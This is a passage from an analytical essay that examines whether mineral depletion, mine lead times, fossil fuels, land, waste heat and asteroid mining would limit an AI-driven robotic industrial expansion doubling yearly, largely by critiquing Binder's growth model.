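This would slow an expansion more in some countries than in others. China could supply most of its own refined metal, while a country that relied on Chinese refineries would have to build its own first. The cost would not be prohibitive. The IEA estimates that diversifying the supply of rare earth magnets would take about $60 billion over ten years, while Amazon alone plans to spend about $220 billion on capital investment in 2026. The delay would matter more than the cost, because an expansion that doubled every year would lose two doublings if it were delayed by two years.

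### How fast industries have grown before

Yearly doubling means growth of 100% a year. These are some of the fastest large expansions of metal production on record.

| Expansion | Yearly output at start and end (million tonnes) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bauxite mining, 1940–1943 | 0.45 to 6.3 | 140% | 0.8 years |
| US aluminium smelting, 1940–1943 | 0.19 to 0.84 | 65% | 1.4 years |
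| Indonesian nickel mining, 2020–2023 | 0.77 to 2.0 | 38% | 2.2 years |
| World lithium mining, 2020–2025 | 0.083 to 0.29 | 29% | 2.8 years |
| Chinese steelmaking, 2000–2007 | 128 to 490 | 21% | 3.6 years |

Only wartime bauxite mining grew by more than 100% a year. German submarines were sinking ships that carried bauxite from South America, so the US government pushed companies to mine known, shallow deposits in Arkansas. Mining can therefore grow this fast when the ore is easy to reach and the government makes it a high priority. But companies mined only 6.3 million tonnes of bauxite ore in 1943. The same amount of copper ore, at a grade of 0.5%, would yield about 30,000 tonnes of copper, roughly the output of one small mine.

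The other expansions were slower, even though each could draw on a much larger economy. American smelters took electricity from dams that were already built or under construction. Chinese steel mills imported much of their ore from Australia and Brazil, and Chinese companies supplied money and equipment for Indonesia's nickel plants. A robotic industrial expansion could not rely on outside supplies in the same way once all its industries had to double together. But none of these earlier industries had unlimited labour, and the peacetime ones slowed when demand did. The record therefore does not rule out yearly doubling, but no metal industry has kept it up for long or at anywhere near the scale of world copper mining.

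### From today's economy to one built for growth

Binder's estimate that output could double in about a year applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The US economy makes a lot of consumer goods and services, but too little machinery and metal to double its output that quickly. Binder uses a transition model to estimate how long it would take to change the mix.

The model divides the economy into 71 industries, each with a stock of buildings and equipment that limits its output. An imaginary planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and which industries to expand. The planner must keep consumption at today's level, replace worn-out equipment and supply every industry with its inputs. The planner uses everything left over to move the economy toward the mix of industries that grows fastest.

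Machinery and primary metals double within months. Both industries are small compared with what rapid growth needs, so the planner immediately sends them a large share of new investment. Electricity grows more slowly because the industry is already big and power plants cost a lot per unit of yearly output. Every other industry needs energy, so Binder uses utility output to measure the economy's size. The table shows how many years it takes to reach two, four and eight times today's level.

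| Assumption | Twice | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free robot labour, today's working hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots at estimated cost, today's working hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots at estimated cost, plants that never stop | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

These figures leave out the delay between paying for new equipment and having it work. Adding delays of about six months for buildings and five weeks for equipment raises the 2.4-year figure to about four years. If half of all output went to investment and every delay lasted six months, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second another 2.3.

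The model's result for primary metals covers smelters, foundries and rolling mills, which is how the US government's tables define that industry. Mines are in a separate industry, which the model treats like any other, so more investment always yields more ore after the same short delay. The model does not include finding deposits or getting permission to mine them. It is good evidence that smelters and machine shops could expand quickly if ore were available, but it does not show that mines could keep up with them.

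### Why delays cost more when growth is fast

Suppose an economy would grow at a rate *a* if new factories started work immediately, but each one takes *τ* years to build. The capacity that opens today comes from investment made *τ* years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−*gτ*). The actual growth rate *g* therefore satisfies

*g* = *a*e^(−*gτ*)

Factories opening now were funded when the economy was smaller, and the faster the economy grows, the smaller it was then compared with today. The table gives the equation's solutions for two economies that, without delays, would double every year and every six months respectively.

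| Delay for all equipment | Doubling time of the slower economy (years) | Doubling time of the faster economy (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 6 months | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 year | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 2.3 years (average mine construction) | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 16.3 years (average mine lead time) | 6.2 | 4.9 |

A 2.3-year delay roughly doubles the slower economy's doubling time but triples the faster one's. With a 16.3-year delay, making factories twice as productive shortens each doubling by little more than a year.

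Binder later gave each industry its own delay, assuming that permits took no time and construction matched the fastest examples on record. With plants running nonstop, growth then fell from 0.79 to 0.68 per year, which lengthens the doubling time from about 10.5 months to just over a year. This slowdown is mild, but it depends on construction times that mines do not currently achieve. If robots built mines three times as fast as people do, construction would take about nine months. An open pit on shallow ore might be built that quickly, since the work is mostly moving earth and assembling a plant. A deep mine that needs a shaft and years of tunnelling almost certainly would not be.

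Mines are a small part of the economy, so a long delay in mining alone would slow the overall expansion less than the table suggests. Companies could start building mines before they needed the metal. If output doubled every year and a mine took 2.3 years to build, the mines under construction would need about four times the capacity of those in operation. That would be expensive but possible for an industry that makes up about 1% of output. With the full lead time of 16.3 years, the mines in preparation would need about 80,000 times the capacity of those in operation, which would be impossible even with planning.

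An expansion would therefore have to start with deposits that companies have already explored, in countries whose governments would approve mines within months. At the mine sizes companies usually choose, known copper deposits could support yearly doubling for only about 19 months, so robots would have to start exploring for more deposits well before the first new mines opened.

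## How much costlier materials would slow growth

Even if the mines opened in time, they would need more machinery for each tonne of metal because their ore would be poorer. To estimate how much this would slow growth, Binder raises the amount of equipment that mines need in his model of the whole economy.

### How the growth model works

Binder starts from the US government's input-output table for 2017, which records what 398 industries bought from one another. From this he works out each industry's inputs per dollar of output, such as how many cents' worth of electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Other accounts list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds, sorted into about 60 types, and he matches each type to the industry that makes it. Because private companies also depend on roads, water systems and public power plants, he adds about $7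 trillion of these to the $27 trillion of private capital. Equipment typically wears out at 10% to 20% a year and structures at 2% to 4%. Finally, he replaces the workers with two new industries, one making robots and the other running data centres.

If nobody consumes anything, an industry's output can go to three uses. Other industries use up part of it, part replaces worn-out capital, and the rest adds to capital. In symbols,

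*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

where *x* lists the yearly output of every industry, *A* contains the recipes, *D* the replacement of worn-out capital and *B* the capital needed per dollar of output. The last term is there because an economy growing at a rate *g* has to add *g* times its present capital each year. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest *g* that all the industries can sustain together. Only one mix of industries achieves it. With any other mix, some industries run short of supplies while others make things that nobody can use yet.

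That mix contains far more heavy industry than today's economy. Machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. A fast-growing economy would therefore use much more metal per dollar of output than today's, which would make it more sensitive to the cost of mining.

In 1945, Wassily Leontief used his input-output tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. This is good evidence that industries' recipes, meaning the inputs they use per unit of output, change slowly over five years of ordinary growth. But an economy that doubled every year would be 32 times as large after five years, and nobody has tested fixed recipes over that much growth.

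Suppose an economy has only two industries, factories that make machines and mines that supply the factories with ore. Producing one machine a year takes 1.20 machines in the factories and 0.05 in the mines. If nothing wears out, 1.25 machines make one new machine a year, so the stock of machines grows at 0.8 per year. If the ore becomes so poor that mines need three times as much machinery, the total rises to 1.35 machines and growth falls to 0.74 per year.

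The general formula is

*g* = *g*₀ / (1 + *s*(*m* − 1))

where *g*₀ is the original growth rate, *s* is mining's original share of all the capital needed and *m* is how many times more capital mining now needs. In the example, *s* is 4% and *m* is 3. The formula ignores wear. With wear, growth falls slightly further, because larger mines also have more equipment to replace.

| Increase in mining's capital needs | Fall in growth if *s* is 1% | Fall in growth if *s* is 4% |
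|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2% | 7% |
| 10 times | 8% | 26% |
| 100 times | 50% | 80% |

Binder puts mining at about 1% of output in his essay for general readers, and at roughly 4% of the "investment supply chain" in the appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. That chain covers everything needed to make new capital goods, including what their suppliers use. Both figures can be right, because most of today's output is services and consumer goods, which need little ore, while machines and buildings need a lot. The 4% figure suits the formula better, because an industry that copies itself consists mostly of machines and buildings.

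### What costlier minerals do to growth

Binder then repeats the full calculation with higher capital needs for one type of mining at a time. Without any increase, growth is 0.788 per year on a wartime schedule, counting the cost of robots and computers but not construction delays. The table gives the growth rate after each increase.

| Type of mining | 2 times the capital | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
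|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.786 | 0.780 | 0.770 | 0.751 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.779 | 0.752 | 0.712 | 0.643 |
| Stone, sand and other non-metals | 0.781 | 0.759 | 0.725 | 0.662 |
| Coal | 0.783 | 0.769 | 0.747 | 0.706 |
| Oil and gas | 0.730 | 0.582 | 0.410 | 0.233 |
| All mining together | 0.695 | 0.498 | 0.320 | 0.166 |

To choose realistic increases, he estimates how much more capital each metal would need in a larger economy. Copper's figures come from the grade curves behind his 1/grade rule, but several of the estimates for other metals are closer to informed guesses.

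| Metal | Economy 2 times today's | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Cobalt | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium and iridium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Nickel does worse than copper because so little of it is in rich ore. Binder cites a finding by Priester and colleagues (2019) that the highest-grade tenth of deposits holds only 1.7% of nickel resources, compared with 15% to 20% for iron and zinc.

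He concludes that realistic cost increases of two to three times for copper, nickel, lead and zinc, and about one and a half times for iron and other ores, would lower growth by about 0.02 per year. The economy would then take about eight days longer to double. His table implies a fall of slightly under 0.01 for metals alone, so the 0.02 figure leaves room for coal, stone and sand to become more expensive too.

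Running the formula backwards gives the share of capital that each row of the table implies. Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining together account for about 0.3%, all metal ores for about 1.5%, and all mining except oil and gas for about 3%, which is close to Binder's 4%. But Binder also writes that copper alone might raise mining's overall multiplier by 0.7 in an economy five times as large. Copper's own multiplier at that size is 2.0, so copper would have to account for 70% of mining's capital. The table implies less than a tenth for copper, nickel, lead and zinc combined. The discrepancy does not change his conclusion, because an overall multiplier of 1.7 would still cut growth by less than 3%.

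The data understate the slowdown, mainly because US industry uses so much scrap. About 70% of American steel comes from electric furnaces that melt mostly scrap, so making steel in the US takes much less iron ore than it would without scrap. In an economy that doubled every year, old equipment could supply hardly any of the metal for new equipment. If the lack of scrap tripled the share of capital in ore mining from 1.5% to 4.5%, a threefold increase in mining's capital needs would cut growth by 8% instead of 3%.

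Binder also counts only the extra capital that mines need. Poorer ore takes more electricity, explosives and grinding steel per tonne of metal, and other industries need capital to produce those. But he also assumes that mining methods never improve, although better methods have so far offset much of the fall in copper grades. Correcting for both seems unlikely to turn a slowdown of a few per cent into a serious one, as long as the ore exists.

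### Fuels that are gone once burned

In the bottom row of the table of growth rates, all mining needs twice as much capital and growth falls by 0.093. Oil and gas account for 0.058 of that, because the industry is bigger than metal mining and nearly every other industry uses its products.

Fuels also run out differently, because burning uses them up. Binder therefore works out how much fuel went into making existing capital and uses that to estimate how much it would take to build more. He estimates that about a third of the oil used went into making capital, partly because investment has averaged a quarter of world output and uses more energy per dollar than the rest of the economy.

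| Fuel | Extracted so far | Recoverable amount left | Used to build present capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil (billion barrels) | 1,572 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Natural gas (trillion cubic metres) | 150 | 790 | 38 |
| Coal (billion tonnes) | 400 | over 9,600 | 130 |

Building a second copy of today's capital would take another 500 billion barrels of oil. Binder adds the oil that vehicles, chemical plants and furnaces would burn in the meantime, for a total of 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. That much oil exists, but extracting it would mean moving from Middle Eastern fields that break even at $27 a barrel to oil sands at $65 and Arctic fields at $90. He expects the capital needed per barrel to roughly double. An economy five times today's size would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, which is more than remains.

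Binder is inconsistent about how far the economy could grow before oil ran out. He writes in his appendix that oil can support only about a doubling of the capital stock, in his main text that a fourfold economy would largely exhaust it, and in his essay "severalfold". The limit depends partly on how fast the economy grows, because faster growth leaves less time to burn oil in running it. If each extra copy of today's capital takes 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, the remaining oil would allow an economy two and a half to three times today's size. People now use about 36 billion barrels a year. In an economy that doubled every year, everyday use would add only about 50 billion barrels to the 500 billion needed for each copy, and the oil would last until the economy was nearly four times today's size.

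The rate of pumping would be a problem much sooner. Using 550 billion barrels in the first year would mean producing oil 15 times as fast as the world does now. The estimate is somewhat high because it is based on copying the whole economy, which Binder acknowledges is only a rough substitute for the industries that make capital goods.

Gas would last longer, since people have extracted only 16% of the recoverable total. Binder estimates that a tenfold economy would raise that share to 88%, and that geology would start to limit growth once the economy reached about eight to ten times today's size. Elsewhere he writes that neither oil nor gas can support more than about twice the present capital, which is inconsistent with his own figures for gas.

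There is enough coal for many more doublings, though miners would have to work deeper and thinner seams. Surface mines in the Powder River Basin of Wyoming and Montana produce coal for $11 a short ton, compared with $60 or more in underground mines in Appalachia. Climate change would limit fossil fuel use much sooner. Burning fossil fuels releases about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so an economy eight times as large with the same mix of fuels would release about 300 billion. At that rate, it would take three or four years to emit 1,000 billion tonnes, which is roughly the most we could emit and still have a good chance of keeping warming below 2°C.

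### Growth on electricity alone

An economy that stopped burning fuel would need much more capital to produce its energy. Binder estimates the effect by replacing each industry's fossil fuel inputs with electricity, assuming one unit of electricity does the work of three units of fuel. Electricity demand then rises by 42%. He models meeting all of that demand with one technology at a time, using cost projections from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory.

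| Energy source | Doubling time at 2023 costs (years) | Doubling time at projected 2035 costs (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels without storage | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Wind | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Nuclear | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Solar panels with four-hour batteries | 1.9 | 1.4 |

With fossil fuels, the same economy would double in 0.88 years at today's extraction costs, and in 1.2 years if oil and gas needed five times as much capital. Replacing fossil fuels with solar power and batteries at 2023 costs would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.37 per year, about twenty times the reduction that Binder expects from costlier minerals.

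Growth with real electrification would probably be slower still. Four hours of storage does not last the night, and one unit of electricity can replace three units of fuel in a car but not in most furnaces, which already turn nearly all the fuel's energy into heat. None of the rows combines electrification with more expensive minerals, although panels, batteries and cables need far more metal than gas turbines do. Mining would therefore take a larger share of capital in an electrified economy. Much lighter panels, replaced every year, could remove most of this penalty if they could be made.

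### When a small cost share misleads

In the formula, mineral costs hardly matter because mining starts with a small share of all capital. Many economists would distrust that reasoning because even an important input can be cheap while it is plentiful. If it becomes scarce, its share of costs can rise until it limits everything else.

How far the share rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. If the elasticity is 2, a 1% rise in the relative price of metal makes producers use 2% less metal relative to other inputs. If it is 0.5, they use only 0.5% less, so they spend a larger share of their money on metal. An elasticity of 1 keeps the share constant.

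A standard formula in growth theory shows what happens when everything except metal keeps growing. Let *K* be all other inputs and *M* the metal in use, both equal to 1 today, with metal receiving 4% of all spending. Output is then

*Y* = (0.96*K*^*ρ* + 0.04*M*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

where *ρ* is 1 minus 1 divided by the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, this simplifies to *Y* = 1/(0.96/*K* + 0.04/*M*). The table keeps metal at today's amount while the other inputs grow.

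| Growth in other inputs | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Metal's share of spending | Output, elasticity 2 | Metal's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 7.4 times | 29% | 9.5 times | 1.3% |
| 100 times | 20 times | 81% | 93 times | 0.4% |
| 1,000 times | 24 times | 98% | 924 times | 0.1% |

With the lower elasticity, output can never exceed 25 times today's level, however many machines the economy adds. Growth slows long before output reaches that limit, because each new machine adds less output than the one before. If growth started at 0.79 per year and stayed proportional to output per unit of other inputs, it would fall to 0.58, 0.16 and then 0.02 in the three rows. With the higher elasticity, it would never fall below about 0.73. Metal's share of spending starts out the same in both cases, so we cannot infer the elasticity from today's share.

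A smaller starting share postpones the limit but doesn't remove it. If metal received 0.26% of spending, roughly the share implied by Binder's row for copper, nickel, lead and zinc, the ceiling would be 385 times today's output instead of 25 times, a difference of only four doublings.

### What the theory of exhaustible resources found

Economists worked out much of this theory in 1974, two years after *The Limits to Growth*, in a special issue of the *Review of Economic Studies*. They asked whether people could maintain their living standards forever with a finite stock of some resource. Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal showed that the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between the resource and capital. If it is below 1, each tonne can support only a limited amount of output, so a finite stock limits total output over all time and consumption must eventually fall to zero.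 If it is above 1, the economy can keep producing without the resource.

Robert Solow examined the case in between, where the elasticity is exactly 1. Consumption can then stay constant forever if capital's share of income is larger than the resource's share, because investment can make up for the shrinking supply. Sinn (1981) credits Solow and Joseph Stiglitz with showing that consumption can also stay constant forever when the elasticity is above 1. Stiglitz named three forces that offset limited resources: technical change, the replacement of resources with capital, and returns to scale.

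These results apply most directly to oil, which people use up. Metal can be reused, so with an elasticity below 1, a fixed stock would cap output instead of forcing it towards zero, apart from the effect of losses to corrosion and waste.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made a similar argument about AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). If production needs many different tasks and they replace each other poorly, growth depends on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve, which economists call weak links. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti later tested the idea on American data. They calculated that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but their existing machines had improved as fast as they actually did, private-sector productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower.

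That is strong evidence that weak links matter for labour, but only indirect evidence for minerals, because a task that can't be automated and a metal in short supply need different remedies. On labour, Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. There is no comparably large stock of metal to move from other uses, since the amount of copper in cars and kitchens is small compared with what an expansion would need.

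*Explosive growth from substitution* discusses research on Britain after 1750, when population, wages and capital all grew quickly. If production had still depended on land as heavily as before, rents should have risen sharply, but they stayed close to flat. Coal and steam power had replaced much of the wood, fodder and muscle that came from land. Land had once limited the whole economy, but it became less important as the economy grew, as it would with an elasticity of substitution above 1.

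Britain managed that escape partly by importing more and more food, cotton and timber grown on other countries' land, and it took generations. *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson, 2021) found that American companies could barely replace energy with other inputs within a year. Over longer periods, higher prices led them to develop technology that used less energy. A fast expansion would leave much less time to develop such technology.

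### How far Binder's estimate reaches

Mining's share of capital starts small, but it rises as materials become more expensive in Binder's model too, which economists who object to the small starting share sometimes overlook. The model uses fixed recipes, so every machine needs as much copper as before however expensive copper becomes (an elasticity of substitution of zero). If mining needs ten times as much capital, its share of the total rises from 4% to 29%, and growth falls by 26%. Binder is right that fixed recipes overstate the damage from any given rise in costs, since engineers would switch materials when they could.

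The model is also too optimistic about supply. A multiplier of 10 means that mines can produce any amount of metal with ten times the capital. The table of elasticities assumes the opposite, that no more metal is available at any price. The truth is somewhere in between and varies by metal, depending on whether poorer ore or a substitute is available at a bearable cost.

Switching to aluminium probably limits how much a copper shortage could slow growth. As a rough illustration, suppose that motors, transformers and cables make up a tenth of all capital and cost 30% more with aluminium wiring. Growth would then fall by about 3%, however scarce copper became, because manufacturers would use aluminium rather than pay an ever-rising price for copper. Heat-resistant alloys and cutting tools have much worse substitutes, so there is no obvious limit on how much a shortage of them could slow growth.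 Such a shortage could hold up machines worth thousands of times as much as the missing metal, an effect that a cost multiplier for mining as a whole would not capture.

How much copper from common rock would slow growth depends heavily on the estimated cost of extraction. Estimates put the price of such copper at 20 to 100 times today's. If the capital for copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining rose as much as the price, growth would fall by about 5% to 20%. Skinner's figures imply that copper from average rock takes about 1,600 times as much energy as copper from good ore. A 1,600-fold increase in capital would cut growth by about 80%, and one doubling would take four and a half years. These calculations assume that the economy doesn't use less copper, so the higher figure mainly measures how valuable substitutes would be.

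Binder's estimates also stop at an economy ten times today's size, which yearly doubling would reach in three years and four months. His figure of 0.02 describes a slowdown over those first few doublings, and he offers no multipliers for an economy a hundred or a thousand times as large. He thinks the question would be out of date by then, because AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones within a few doublings and the technology they developed would change production long before minerals ran short. This is plausible, but it rests on an expectation about inventions rather than a calculation from industrial data.

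Faster production methods could make mining more important. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes an economy that drops the offices and services that exist only for human workers, uses cheaper and shorter-lived equipment, and returns to older methods that used less capital and more labour. He estimates that these changes would raise the growth rate to between 1 and 2 per year, but he does not recalculate the effect of depletion.

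Removing an office block saves concrete and steel but doesn't reduce the equipment needed to mine the copper in a motor. If the capital needed outside mining fell by half while mines needed as much as before, mining's share of the total would rise from 4% to nearly 8%. A tenfold increase in mining's capital needs would then cut growth by about 40% instead of 26%. Lighter equipment would offset part of this by using less metal. But because the economy would need less capital overall, it would also grow faster and reach the poorer ores sooner.

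## Whether energy, land or heat would push industry into space before metals do

Binder expects costlier minerals to slow the first few doublings only slightly. An expansion that got through those doublings would still need room for its power plants and a way to get rid of its heat. We can compare these limits with the limits on metal by counting how many doublings each allows, whatever the speed of growth.

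### How many doublings each limit allows

At a sunny site, Binder's solar film would deliver about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. If it covered all the land on Earth, it would produce about 6 petawatts at that rate. The world now uses about 18 terawatts, so energy use could grow 333-fold, or double 8.4 times.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures, an increase of 11.6 doublings to 54 petawatts. But only about 30 petawatts of sunlight falls on land, so their figure would also require panels at sea, and much more efficient ones than Binder's. Covering every ocean with his film would add about 14 petawatts, less than two more doublings.

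The table compares these limits with earlier ones for metals. It starts from today's economy and assumes that energy use grows in proportion to output.

| Limit | Doublings |
|---|---|
| Copper in identified and undiscovered deposits, whole economy on present designs | 2.9 |
| Tin reserves, Binder's solar power system only | 4.7 |
| Solar panels on 10% of ice-free land | 4.9 |
| One petawatt of heat from fuels and reactors | 5.8 |
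| Copper reserves, solar power system only | 5.9 |
| Copper in identified and undiscovered deposits, solar power system only | 8.3 |
| Solar panels on all land | 8.4 |
| Davidson and colleagues' limit for solar power on Earth | 11.6 |
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 13 |
| Copper in the top kilometre of all land, present designs | 13.8 |
| The Sun's whole output | 44 |

For the power system alone, copper and land would run out almost together, at 8.3 and 8.4 doublings. The match is a coincidence and disappears once the rest of the economy is included. To reach 6 petawatts with the copper in ore deposits, the whole economy would have to use about 2% as much copper per unit of output as it does now. Copper would run short several doublings before land unless engineers could replace nearly all of it with aluminium, in which case land would be the earlier limit.

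Land would also become a problem well before panels covered all of it, since people need space for farms, forests and homes. Ten percent of ice-free land would support 4.9 doublings, about as many as tin reserves would. Unlike land, tin reserves can grow through exploration. Some countries would also run out of land sooner than others. With panels on every square metre, Japan would run out after fewer than five doublings and the United States after about seven.

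These counts could easily be off by one doubling, because most of today's 18 terawatts is the heat content of fuel. If electricity did the same work with half the energy, every energy limit in the table would allow one more doubling. Efficiency gains could help some industries far more than others. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips could eventually do about a million times as much computing per joule. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy. An economy that mostly ran computers could therefore keep growing for much longer after its energy supply levelled off than one that mostly built machines.

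### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Burning fuel, splitting uranium and fusing hydrogen add heat to the Earth because they release energy that would otherwise have stayed stored. The planet then warms until it radiates the extra energy into space. A warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, and this relation can be used to estimate how much a given amount of added power would warm the planet.

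Several authors have calculated when growth in energy use would make the oceans boil. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, give the time to any such limit as *k*/*r*, where *r* is the growth rate of energy use and *k* is the natural logarithm of the factor by which energy use can grow before reaching the limit. For boiling, *k* is 10.0. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, uses the same physics and gets a *k* of 9.4.

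| Estimate | Growth in energy use per year | Years until the oceans boil |
|---|---|---|
| Naudé, historical growth | 2.3% | 414 |
| Nachtrieb and Smith, growth rate of AI's electricity use | 15% | 67 |
| Naudé, after a superintelligence | 31.5% | 30 |
| Naudé's *k* with yearly doubling | 100% | 14 |

Naudé's abstract gives 26 years for the third row because of an arithmetic error. He multiplies 35% economic growth by 0.9 to get the growth in energy use, but writes the result as 35% instead of 31.5%.

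The two values of *k* differ because Nachtrieb and Smith start from the Earth's temperature as seen from space, about −18°C, while Naudé starts from the surface average of 15°C. Using the surface temperature would shorten Nachtrieb and Smith's figure of 67 years by about five years. A larger problem is that they apply AI's growth rate to all the world's energy use, although AI used only 1.5% of electricity in 2024. If AI's energy use alone grew at 15% a year, the oceans would boil in roughly a century.

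DSHR's Blog's *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out that the Earth would become uninhabitable long before it reached boiling point. Naudé's formula gives about 0.6°C of surface warming for a petawatt of added heat, but it leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which traps more heat. Climate scientists estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the surface by around 3°C. A petawatt spread over the Earth's surface is about 2 watts per square metre, so on that basis it would cause about 1.5°C of warming, and 6 petawatts would cause about 9°C.

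An economy running on reactors would add a petawatt of heat after 5.8 doublings. Reactors release about three units of heat for each unit of electricity, so that petawatt would come with only about a third of a petawatt of electricity. Solar panels on a tenth of ice-free land could supply half a petawatt, so nuclear power would do little to relieve the shortage of land. Because the oceans take decades to warm fully, an economy that doubled every year could build many times a safe amount of reactor capacity before anyone measured the warming.

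Solar panels mostly use energy that was going to heat the Earth anyway, but they also change how much sunlight the ground reflects. Suppose a pale desert reflects 35% of sunlight and the panels on it reflect 10%. At a site that receives 200 watts per square metre, the panels would absorb an extra 50 watts while generating 40 watts of electricity, so they would add more heat than they produced in electricity. Over dark forest or ocean, they would add little or none. Designers could remove most of the extra heat by making panels reflect the infrared light they can't use, which is roughly a fifth of the energy in sunlight.

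Researchers disagree about how soon these limits would matter. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, heat will limit AI in the coming decades more than data or money will. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers it "very unlikely" that physical limits would block explosive growth this century, because the economy is so far from them. That is convincing for the start of an expansion, but if energy use doubled every year, a mostly nuclear economy would be adding a petawatt of heat within six years.

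### When metal from space would pay

Energy is not the main obstacle to getting things into space. A kilogram in low Earth orbit has about 33 megajoules more energy than on the ground, slightly less than the 37 megajoules that Binder gives for producing a kilogram of copper. Leaving the Moon takes only about 2.8 megajoules per kilogram. Real rockets use much more than these minimums. SpaceX's Starship burns roughly a thousand tonnes of methane per flight, or about 330 megajoules per kilogram of payload if it carries 150 tonnes. But that methane costs a few dollars per kilogram of payload, and on Skinner's figures, extracting a kilogram of copper from average rock would take about 600 times as much energy.

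Launch prices are far higher than the cost of fuel. Next Spaceflight, a website that tracks launches, lists SpaceX's Falcon 9 at $74 million for up to 22,800 kilograms, or about $3,250 per kilogram. Prices for small customers who share a rocket start at $350,000 for 50 kilograms, or $7,000 per kilogram. The Falcon 9's advertised price has risen from $62 million in 2018 to $67 million in 2022 and about $74 million now, according to the industry website New Space Economy.

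Starship might be much cheaper. Okafor (2026), in *Voyager's 10-K Accidentally Disclosed the Most Important Number in Space Economics*, reports that Voyager Technologies will pay $90 million for one flight, or $600 per kilogram with a full load of 150 tonnes. Starship has yet to demonstrate that capacity. According to Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026), it put 26 satellites into orbit on each of its flights of 28 September and 13 November 2026, out of a maximum of 60.

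Bringing material back from space has so far cost far more than any metal is worth. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission spent about $1.16 billion to return 121.6 grams of the asteroid Bennu in 2023, or $9.5 billion per kilogram. A mining company would spend much less per kilogram, since this was a scientific mission that needed a small, clean sample. But the company would have to cut the cost by a factor of about 190,000 to match a platinum price of $50,000 per kilogram.

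A metal asteroid that resembled typical iron meteorites would contain about 90% iron, 8% nickel, 0.02% copper and 20 grams of platinum per tonne. Each kilogram would hold roughly a dollar's worth of platinum and a fifth of a cent's worth of copper.

The cost of extracting them depends mainly on how much rock or metal each kilogram of equipment can process. A new Latin American copper mine costs about $95 for each tonne of ore it can process in a year. If the plant costs about $10 per kilogram, each kilogram of plant processes around 100 kilograms of ore a year. I assume that equipment on an asteroid would do as well, last ten years and recover everything, so each kilogram would process about one tonne over its lifetime.

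The equipment also has to get there. *Project CERES* (2026), a design study for a refuelling station on the dwarf planet Ceres, estimates that each kilogram delivered there requires 6.3 kilograms in low Earth orbit. This ratio is cautious for near-Earth asteroids, which are easier to reach. The last three columns of the table give the price at which each metal alone would cover the whole cost.

| Launch price per kilogram | Equipment price per kilogram | Platinum per kilogram | Copper per kilogram | Iron per kilogram |
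|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,250 (Falcon 9) | $10,000 | $1.5 million | $150,000 | $34 |
| $600 (Starship) | $1,000 | $240,000 | $24,000 | $5.30 |
| $100 (robotic economy) | $100 | $37,000 | $3,700 | $0.81 |

In the last row, platinum would be profitable at a market price of $50,000 per kilogram, but copper would cost about 370 times its present price. Estimates for copper from common rock are lower, at 20 to 100 times the present price, so a robotic economy that had used up its copper ore would do better to mine basalt than asteroids. But if each kilogram of equipment on an asteroid could process ten times as much metal, the copper would cost $370 per kilogram, or about 37 times the present price, which is within the range for common rock.

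All these prices are probably too low, because they leave out the trip home, failed missions and the difficulty of cutting up solid metal in almost no gravity. Selling several metals together would help, but copper would still be a tiny by-product of platinum mining. If asteroids supplied about 360 tonnes of platinum a year, as much as the world now mines of platinum and palladium combined, the same material would contain 3,600 tonnes of copper, which mines on Earth produce in about an hour and a half.

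Smith (2026), in *Will AstroForge Collapse the PGM Market?*, is more optimistic about platinum-group metals. Smith expects AstroForge, a startup that wants to mine them from asteroids, to earn very high gross margins at current prices. Smith also finds that prices would fall towards the cost of asteroid mining only after all production had moved off the Earth, because while buyers still need some metal from mines on Earth, the price has to cover those mines' costs. Gross margins exclude the cost of developing the spacecraft, which would dominate an early mission's budget. AstroForge lost contact with its first deep-space probe soon after launch in February 2025.

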